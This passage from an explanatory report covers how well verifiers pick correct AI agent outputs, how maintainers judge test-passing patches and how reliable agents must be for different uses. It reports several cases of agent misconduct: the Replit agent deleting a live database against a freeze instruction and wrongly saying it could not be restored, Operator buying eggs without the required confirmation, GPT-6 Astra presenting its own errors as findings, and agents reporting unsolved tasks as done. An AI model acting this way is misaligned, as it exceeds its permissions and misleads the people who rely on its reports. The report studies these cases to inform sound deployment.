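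### Voting and reward models in 2024

Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that methods for selecting an answer improved little as the number of samples grew, even though a right answer was more often among them. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 problems from MATH, a set of word problems, up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples and on 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried selecting an answer without the answer key by taking the most common one, the one a reward model scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

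A vote misses rare right answers, but a scoring model could still find them if their reasoning looks different from that behind wrong answers. To see whether it might, the researchers read 105 samples with right answers to easier school problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. The right answers were mostly not lucky guesses, so a better scoring model could have used the reasoning to identify them.

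In the same experiments, an agent solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software faults, with one attempt and 56% with 250. The hidden tests picked the winning patches, so the 56% depends on oracle selection. Later experiments on software repair replaced those tests with verifiers that a user could have.

### Checklists written for each fault

A developer reviewing a patch without good tests reads the surrounding code to work out what a correct fix has to do. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote a checklist of about 13 to 26 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover whether the patch changes only what it needs to, does what the bug report asks, avoids cheating, such as by weakening the tests, and should run without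 errors.

GPT-5 then read each patch and marked every criterion as met or not met. A patch that meets criteria worth 27 of 30 points scores 0.9, and the patch with the highest score is selected. Scoring doesn't require running the code, so nobody has to set up a working copy of every project.

Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, made 16 attempts at each fault. The researchers also tried four other verifiers on the same patches. Their results give these recovered shares:

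| How the verifier scores a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the checklist | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-5 judges the patch directly | 50% | 41% |
| By similarity to a patch that Claude wrote | 43% | 38% |
| With tests that Claude wrote | 38% | 36% |
| By similarity to the other 15 patches | 37% | 31% |

Tests did worse than checklists, even though tests run the code. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that a generated test has to both run in the project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones. If Claude failed to produce a usable test file, every patch for that fault scored zero.

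The checklist scores separate good and bad patches fairly well. When one of Qwen3-32B's patches that passed the hidden tests was paired at random with one that failed, the passing patch scored higher 89% of the time. But those pairs mix easy and hard faults. Picking a working patch is much harder when only a few of the 16 patches for a fault work, because one of them has to outscore all the failing ones.

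Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are also much stronger than the agents they checked. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 fixes 77.2% of these faults in one attempt, while its checklists raised the two Qwen models to 40.6% and 54.2%. A user with access to Sonnet 4.5 would do better to ask it for the patch. The experiment shows that a strong model can choose well among a weaker model's attempts, but not that it can choose as well among its own.

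### Trained scorers

Many open verifiers are language models trained on successful and failed attempts. The verifier reads an attempt and predicts whether it solved the problem. The attempt's score is the verifier's probability of answering "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried four such verifiers in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, on 32 attempts per fault by their own agents, which come in three sizes. The best verifier for each agent added 7.9 points for the smallest, 5.2 for the middle one and 4.5 for the largest, while oracle selection would have added 26.0, 21.0 and 19.7. The gap between the verifier's picks and oracle selection kept widening as the number of attempts grew.

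Even these gains slightly overstate what a user would get, because the best verifier differed between agents and a user has to choose one before seeing the results. SWE-Lego-Verifier-8B gave the best result for the largest agent and tied for the best with the smallest, but it was the worst of the four for the middle one. Averaged over all 12 combinations of agent and verifier, the recovered share is 21%.

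### Simulated test runs

A model can also predict what a test run would report. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *SWE-World*, using records of real test runs. It reads a patch and the tests, writes a test report and predicts whether the patch passes. The researchers queried it three times about each of eight patches and chose the patch with the most passes. This raised success from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two trained scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

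A user could not expect to get the 68.2%, because the simulator's input includes the hidden tests and the reference patch, which is the project's own solution. The simulator is still useful for training agents cheaply, because it replaces the machinery for running the tests. The gains of 4.4 and 4.6 points from the two trained scorers are a better guide to real use.

The simulator makes many mistakes even with the answer key. Sun and colleagues report that it accepted 77% of the working patches in a separate test, and their figures for accuracy and precision imply that it accepted about 27% of the failing ones. When a user can run a test, running it is therefore more reliable than predicting its result.

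### Comparing and merging patches

*PatchFusion*, a program by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), described in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, uses neither tests nor a language model to choose. It relies on agreement between patches:

1. It groups patches that change related files and use similar names in the code.
2. It picks a representative patch from the group with the most support.
3. It keeps the edits that also appear in other patches and removes those that don't, if the result passes its safeguards.

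Merging attempts can fix a bug that no single attempt fixed. In one case, Django opened a database program with an empty set of environment variables. Three of the six candidate patches corrected the code that prepares the variables, and the other three corrected the code that passes them on. The fix needed both changes, so all six patches failed. Because each change appeared in three patches, PatchFusion combined them, and the merged patch passed the official tests.

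On SWE-bench Verified, random picks would repair 388 of the 500 faults on average, and oracle selection would repair 443. PatchFusion repaired 426, recovering 69% of the gap. The next best method, picking the patch most similar to the others, repaired 403. Filtering with the projects' existing tests before taking the most common patch helped little, raising the total from 384 to 392. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 396 faults when it chose a patch but only 317 when it wrote a new one from the candidates, partly because 96 of the new patches could not be applied to the code.

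The six patches for each fault came from six different systems. Systems built by different companies tend to make different mistakes, so an edit that several of them make is more likely to be right. Repeated attempts by one agent share more mistakes. The gain is also smaller compared with the best of the six systems, which repaired 396 faults alone. A user would have to run five more systems to repair 30 more.

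Yang and colleagues also tested PatchFusion on ten samples per fault from a single model, using 371 faults in Java programs. Randomly picked patches passed the stored tests on an average of 47.3 faults, and PatchFusion's patches passed on 87. The published percentages imply that oracle selection would have reached about 135, so PatchFusion closed about 45% of the gap between random and oracle selection. Without its merging step, PatchFusion found 68% of the available repairs with two samples but only 58% with ten. As in the other experiments, the number of available repairs grew faster than the number the verifier found.

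### Comparing whole runs with a general model

When a user has no verifier trained for the task, an ordinary language model can judge the runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model compare two runs and rate each on a 20-level scale. Taking only the most probable rating led to ties in 27% of comparisons. The method instead averages all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives a 60% probability to 15 and a 40% probability to 10, the run gets 13. The method then picks the run that does best in a small tournament.

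This raised the share of pairs in which the right run scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5% on tasks in a computer terminal, and combining three separate criteria raised it to 78.3%. Picking the right run is still hard when most runs are wrong. At 78.3%, one right run would outscore all four wrong runs in a group of five only 38% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two agents with three runs per fault, using each agent's own model as the verifier. Success rose by 0.4 points for MiniMax-M2.7, at 3.5 times the cost of a single run, and by 1.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 4.2 times the cost.

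### How much each verifier recovered

| Experiment | Agent | k | pass@1 | best@k | pass@k | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, checklists | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Ludwig and colleagues, best of four trained scorers | SWE-Hero-7B | 32 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
| | SWE-Hero-14B | 32 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
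| | SWE-Hero-32B | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues, merging patches | Six systems | 6 | 77.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |
| | Seven models, several programming languages | 7 | 70.8% | 78.7% | 87.7% | 47% |
| | One model, Java faults | 10 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 36.4% | 45% |
| Zou and colleagues, comparing whole runs | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

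For the six systems and the seven models, pass@1 is the average result of picking one system at random. The table omits SWE-World because its verifier had the answer key.

The recovered share was highest when the verifier had something the agent lacked, such as a stronger model's reading of the code or patches from other systems, and lowest when an agent's own model judged its runs. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this caused the difference in recovered share. The two lowest figures are also imprecise, because the reported margins on the success rates are about 0.5 to 1.4 points and the whole gap is only 7 or 8 points.

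Even when the recovered share is high, the picked patch can still be wrong. In the checklist experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, 46% of the picks failed the hidden tests, so the user still has to check each result.

### Verifiers that run their own checks

The basic weakness of scoring a written record is that it may not show whether the work was done properly. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that inspects the finished work. One model derives the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard to "the provided tests pass". Other models propose checks, run them on the files the agent left behind and review the evidence. Fixed rules then turn the evidence into a verdict, which can be that the result remains unverified.

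The new verifier was tested on 89 terminal tasks with five runs each. On 53 tasks, all five runs passed or all five failed, so it made no difference which run was picked. On the other 36, the new verifier picked a passing run on 30, while the same model scoring the written records did so on 24. A different model had reached about 28 with the scoring method. The written records contained little that helped the scoring model judge the runs, and 139 of its 180 scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

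The figure of 30 is probably too high for a user who needs one answer. Several runs can tie for first place, and Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of the tied runs passed, but a user would have to pick one. An operator could also use the verdicts to send only the unverified results to a person.

### Checking actions before the agent takes them

All these methods run complete attempts and then discard most of them. SWE-Verifier, the main system of Zou and colleagues, works within a single attempt. A small model scores each action the agent proposes, such as an edit or a command, before the agent executes it. If the score is high enough, the agent executes the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.

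To train the small model, the researchers sampled different actions at the same point in successful runs, carried them out to see what happened, and had GPT-5.6 rate them. Once trained, the small model has to judge an action without seeing its result.

| Method with MiniMax-M2.7 | Faults repaired | Cost relative to one plain run |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three complete runs, one picked | 75.9% | 3.50 |
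| Comparing alternatives at every step, judged by the agent's model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 |

SWE-Verifier asked for alternatives at 3.4% of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the success rate from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost, matching picking from three complete runs. These costs exclude running the small model.

The gains are small compared with the margins of error, and the researchers tuned the score threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 tasks from the same benchmark. The small model still reached 76.9% without its special training, so most of the gain may come from reconsidering a few doubtful actions. The lower cost is the clearer result. Because the agent does not execute the rejected actions, the approach could also suit tasks such as issuing refunds, where a failed attempt does harm, but the experiments covered only software repair.

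### Proofs that a computer can check

Selection is nearly exact when the result is a formal proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, includes such a checker. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct try to prove each of 130 statements in Lean up to 10,000 times. Any user can run the checker that graded the proofs, so best@k equals pass@k and the recovered share is 100%. With enough attempts, this small model exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate.

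Proof checking now works on ordinary software too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A program can check whether each proof is valid, so Claude could fail many times without adding to anyone's work.

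People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants a proof that a program sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

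One of Claude's proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. The proof does not rule out a wrong result or a crash on a longer input, so a customer has to decide whether it is enough.

Extra attempts can make this problem worse if the agent writes the statement as well as the proof. Weak statements are often easier to prove, so keeping the first attempt that passes favours them. A person can avoid this by setting the statement before the agent starts.

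### Which kinds of task close the gap

The gap between best-of-k and single-attempt success closes for formal proofs of a fixed statement, and it nearly closed for short contest programs. On one set of problems, Codex recovered between 70% and 94% of the gap by using the example tests printed with each problem. For both proofs and programs, the user already has a check that takes little compute and rejects most or all wrong attempts.

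Repairs to existing software fall in between. A project's old tests show whether a patch broke something, but often not whether it fixed the new fault, so the verifier has to judge that from the code and the bug report. Current evidence suggests that a team running one agent repeatedly with an open verifier will recover about a fifth to a third of the gap. Patches from several different systems, or a verifier much stronger than the agent, can recover more than half. Extra attempts may still be worthwhile at the lower rate, since repairing 5 percentage points more of the faults could save labor worth more than the computing costs.

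The gap stays wide for math problems without a formal proof when right answers are rare. But Brown and colleagues tested old models, and newer ones would do better on the same problems.

None of these experiments tested customer service, where the agent works with a company's records. A failed attempt there can look like a normal conversation, as in the Thinkingbox tests. A verifier would have to work out from the company's policy which records should have changed, which is much of the original task. Nobody has shown that a company could identify the successful customer service attempts without an answer key.

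## Expert judgements of work that passed automatic tests

In the software experiments, a patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Those tests can miss bugs, and they don't measure how hard the code is to read or maintain. Only people who know the project can judge whether it would accept the patch.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes to merge, or accept, into an open-source project. METR (2026) paid four of them to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model had attempted each of 95 faults in these projects once. Of the patches reviewed, 265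 had passed the hidden tests.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the faults, its adjusted rate is 50%.

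The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which implies that the maintainers accepted slightly less than 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches.

Dividing by 68% treats the rejections of human patches as noise that affects agents' patches equally. If the projects have instead become stricter over the years, the unadjusted figure is the right one for a developer who wants code merged today. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable. Even when METR counted any patch rated more than 80% of the way there as good enough, the agents' scores were only about half of their test scores.

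The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- The patch did not fix the fault, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are strictly false positives, since code that doesn't work passed the tests. The third concerns a standard the tests didn't measure. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

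The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the judgements.

### Whether acceptance is catching up

Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and METR treats the apparent trend as weak evidence.

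METR also estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. Both estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, played down gaps of this size in a comment in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take between 8 and 16 months.

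METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. These caveats weaken any comparison between agents and people based on the study. They matter less for pass@k, because the attempts behind a pass@k score don't get a maintainer's comments either.

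Other conditions affected the judgements in different ways. The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them. They might also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the 68%. METR told them to overlook missing tests, although a real project would often ask for them. Seeing the same fault several times did not make them noticeably harsher or more lenient.

An earlier, smaller comparison came out worse for the agent. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one was functionally wrong. The staff estimated that a person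 would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours, so these patches were still useful as drafts. The human solutions in this comparison changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the two rejection rates are not comparable.

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models. The closest equivalent is a benchmark by the company Cognition, for which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for merging. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on its hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists another benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, on which four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, share the top score of 34.7% for solutions that are both correct and in good taste.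 Both benchmarks use harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so their low scores don't measure how many of a 2026 model's test-passing patches a maintainer would reject. They suggest, however, that models still often fall short of experienced developers' standards.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict, so a score can understate what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests loaded a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used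 any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The audit covered the problems most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of all 500. METR found fewer such flaws when its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 faults, and the maintainers would have merged a patch for only one of them. That sample was small and not random, and a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style.

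Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0%, failing 25 problems on average, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 problems that OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A strong model can guess some missing details from a project's conventions, and it may also have memorized them from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

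OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%, so automated audits may miss flaws that inflate scores.

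When a model scores 95%, at most 5% of its attempts can be good work that overly strict tests rejected, but a much larger share could be bad work that lax tests passed.

### What happens to pass@k

Suppose an agent passes the tests in half of its attempts at every task, and a maintainer would reject half of the passing patches. How these rejections affect the results of repeated attempts depends on whether they are spread over all tasks or concentrated on some. The last column of the table shows a concentrated case, in which the maintainer would accept every passing patch on half of the tasks and none on the other half.

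| | Passes the tests | Acceptable, if spread evenly | Acceptable, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Five attempts, hidden tests pick one | 96.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Five attempts, a maintainer picks one | – | 76.3% | 48.4% |
| All five attempts | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The benchmark would report a pass@5 of 97%. But a user who had the hidden tests, and so could do oracle selection, would get an acceptable patch only 48% of the time. Having a maintainer read all five patches would raise this to 76% at best, and would not help if the agent makes the same kind of mistake on every attempt at a task. METR's study can't show which column is closer to the truth, because each model made only one attempt per fault. Habits such as ignoring a project's conventions probably recur across attempts.

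The same discount would apply to the verifier experiments, which used hidden tests for grading. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches in every group, the rise from 22.6% to 40.6% with checklists would shrink to one from about 11% to 20%. The recovered share would stay at 63%, but the user would gain 9 percentage points instead of 18.

### Freelance projects and office work

Much paid work has no automatic tests. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animated advertisements, floor plans and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

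Scores have risen quickly. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These agents already had help from a verifier, a second agent that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

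Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge that opens and inspects the files. It tuned the judge to match the human acceptance rate on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, where people accepted 8.3%, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people accepted 6.3%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, people had rejected at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it accepted and at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 ones. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing agents than for deciding which work to deliver.

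One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors arise. A client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a 3D model whose crude, misshapen form a judge would see only by opening the file.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report on models given the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, but the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly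 automate that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the employee standard.

### Research papers judged by the original authors

Research is even harder to check, because a reviewer has to decide whether the question was answered at all. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results on a conference's scale from 1 to 6.

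The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

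The agents could consult their own AI reviewer and outside ones. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and in their final reports they cited the most lenient of the outside reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

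Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers, but reviewers' decisions are unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of getting in, ten submissions would have a 65% chance of at least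 one acceptance.

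## How reliable an agent must be for different uses

How reliable an agent must be depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it in time. A programmer who spots a bad suggestion can reject it and lose only a few seconds. If an agent refunds the wrong customer before anyone notices, the company loses the money.

### The break-even rate without review

Suppose a person would do a task for H, one run of the agent costs c, and a failure that nobody notices costs L. If nobody reviews the results, the agent's expected cost per task is c + (1 − p)L, where p is its success rate. This is less than H when

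p > 1 − (H − c)/L

With H = $200, c = $5 and L = $2,000, the agent saves $195 per task, and one failure cancels the savings from about ten tasks. The agent has to succeed slightly more than 90% of the time to break even. Each tenfold increase in L cuts the break-even failure rate by a factor of ten.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $500 | 61% |
| $2,000 | 90.3% |
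| $20,000 | 99.0% |
| $200,000 | 99.9% |
| $2 million | 99.99% |

The price of a run matters much less. If a run costs $50 instead of $5, the threshold for a $2,000 failure rises only to 92.5%. The threshold is high for tasks that people already do cheaply. If it costs $5 to have a clerk process a refund, an agent run costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $900, the agent needs a success rate of 99.5%.

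The formula assumes that the person never fails. If the person makes an equally costly mistake on a share e of tasks, the threshold falls by e. With an e of 2% and a $200,000 failure, the agent needs a success rate of 97.9% instead of 99.9%. As L grows, the threshold approaches the person's success rate, which can be well below 100%.

The formula also assumes that every failure goes unnoticed. If the agent reported half of its failures and a person then did those tasks for $200 each, the average failure would cost $1,100, and the threshold would fall from 90% to 82%. Agents often don't report failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44%. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, recent models' ratings have generally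 become better at separating successes from failures, but on GAIA they have not improved noticeably, and for some of the newest models they got worse.

L is an average over all unnoticed failures, so a few very expensive ones can dominate it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $1,000 each and one costs $100,000. The average is $1,990, which gives a success-rate threshold of 90%. A trial with 30 failures would include none of the expensive kind about three quarters of the time, and the company would then set L at $1,000 and accept an agent with a success rate of 81%. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic harm.

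### From suggestions to safety functions

The table applies the $200 task to five kinds of use.

| Use | What a failure costs | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions a user chooses among | A few seconds to reject it | Can be well below 50% |
| Drafts a person checks | Checking and repair | Depends on the cost of review |
| Unattended actions that can be undone | $250 to undo and redo the task | 22%, if someone notices every failure |
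| Unattended actions that cannot be undone | $2,000 to $20,000 | 90% to 99% |
| Safety-critical functions | Injury or death | Set by standards and regulators |

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give examples of the first three uses in *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which they interviewed 20 teams with agents in service or in a pilot. At one company, an agent recommends fixes when computer systems fail, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Another team's agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A third agent maintains computing infrastructure. It can explore freely, but only in an isolated copy, and its changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the live system. The paper gives no success rates for these agents.

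OpenAI has published success rates for agents used by its own research staff, who remain responsible for the work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks done unaided, and 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. All three rates are below the 90% threshold, but an agent that completes nearly half of the research tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they can tell which ones it completed.

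The 22% for reversible actions looks surprisingly low. Undoing a mistake for $50 and then paying a person $200 to do the task costs $250, not much more than the $195 saved by a success. But nobody can undo a mistake until somebody notices it. A wrong address in a customer database is easy to correct, but if nobody finds it before the parcel ships, it costs as much as an irreversible error.

Payments are the clearest example of an irreversible action. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen without getting the confirmation it was supposed to get before any purchase. They also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model they tested. Advice can also be irreversible once somebody acts on it. They mention a New York City chatbot that gave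 businesses illegal advice.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system if its failures are unpredictable. The formula implies that a 90% success rate is more than enough for use without review if a failure costs $500, but far too low if it costs $20,000.

### What teams with deployed agents accept

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in service or in a pilot. Of these, 38% named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, against 17% for compliance. The study reports no minimum success rate. Teams mostly limited what their agents could do:

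- 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.
- 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a predefined structure.
- 52% of the systems mainly served the company's own employees, who can catch errors before customers see them.
- 74% of the teams relied on people to check whether outputs were correct.

Limiting the number of steps an agent takes makes sense because errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and one wrong step ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time over ten steps and about 37% over a hundred.

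Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied instead on customer feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between versions, so most could not have measured p precisely enough to compare it with a threshold. The insurance team learned about some errors only when a claim lost money or a patient's approval came late.

The survey probably overstates how well agents work in general, because teams whose agents failed before launch are not among the 86. It also dates from April to November 2025, and teams may let newer models take more steps. In a newer Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking answers. This does not show what error rate people would accept.

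Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record of editing documentation would not count towards permission to change a database, and some actions would always need a person's approval. This fits the formula because p and L differ between classes of action.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. He was working closely with it, but nobody approved the deletion, so the agent was unattended for that one action.

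The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Lemkin's instruction left the agent able to delete the data. If an agent has access only to a separate development database, the same mistake deletes a copy that an engineer can replace and leaves the company's live records intact. Separating the databases is usually much easier than raising an agent's success rate from 99% to 99.99%, and it also protects against failures that nobody thought to test.

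Backups offer the same protection only if the agent can't reach them. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the original data and the recovery data. Whether a deletion is reversible therefore depends on the company's system.

### Numerical targets in safety engineering

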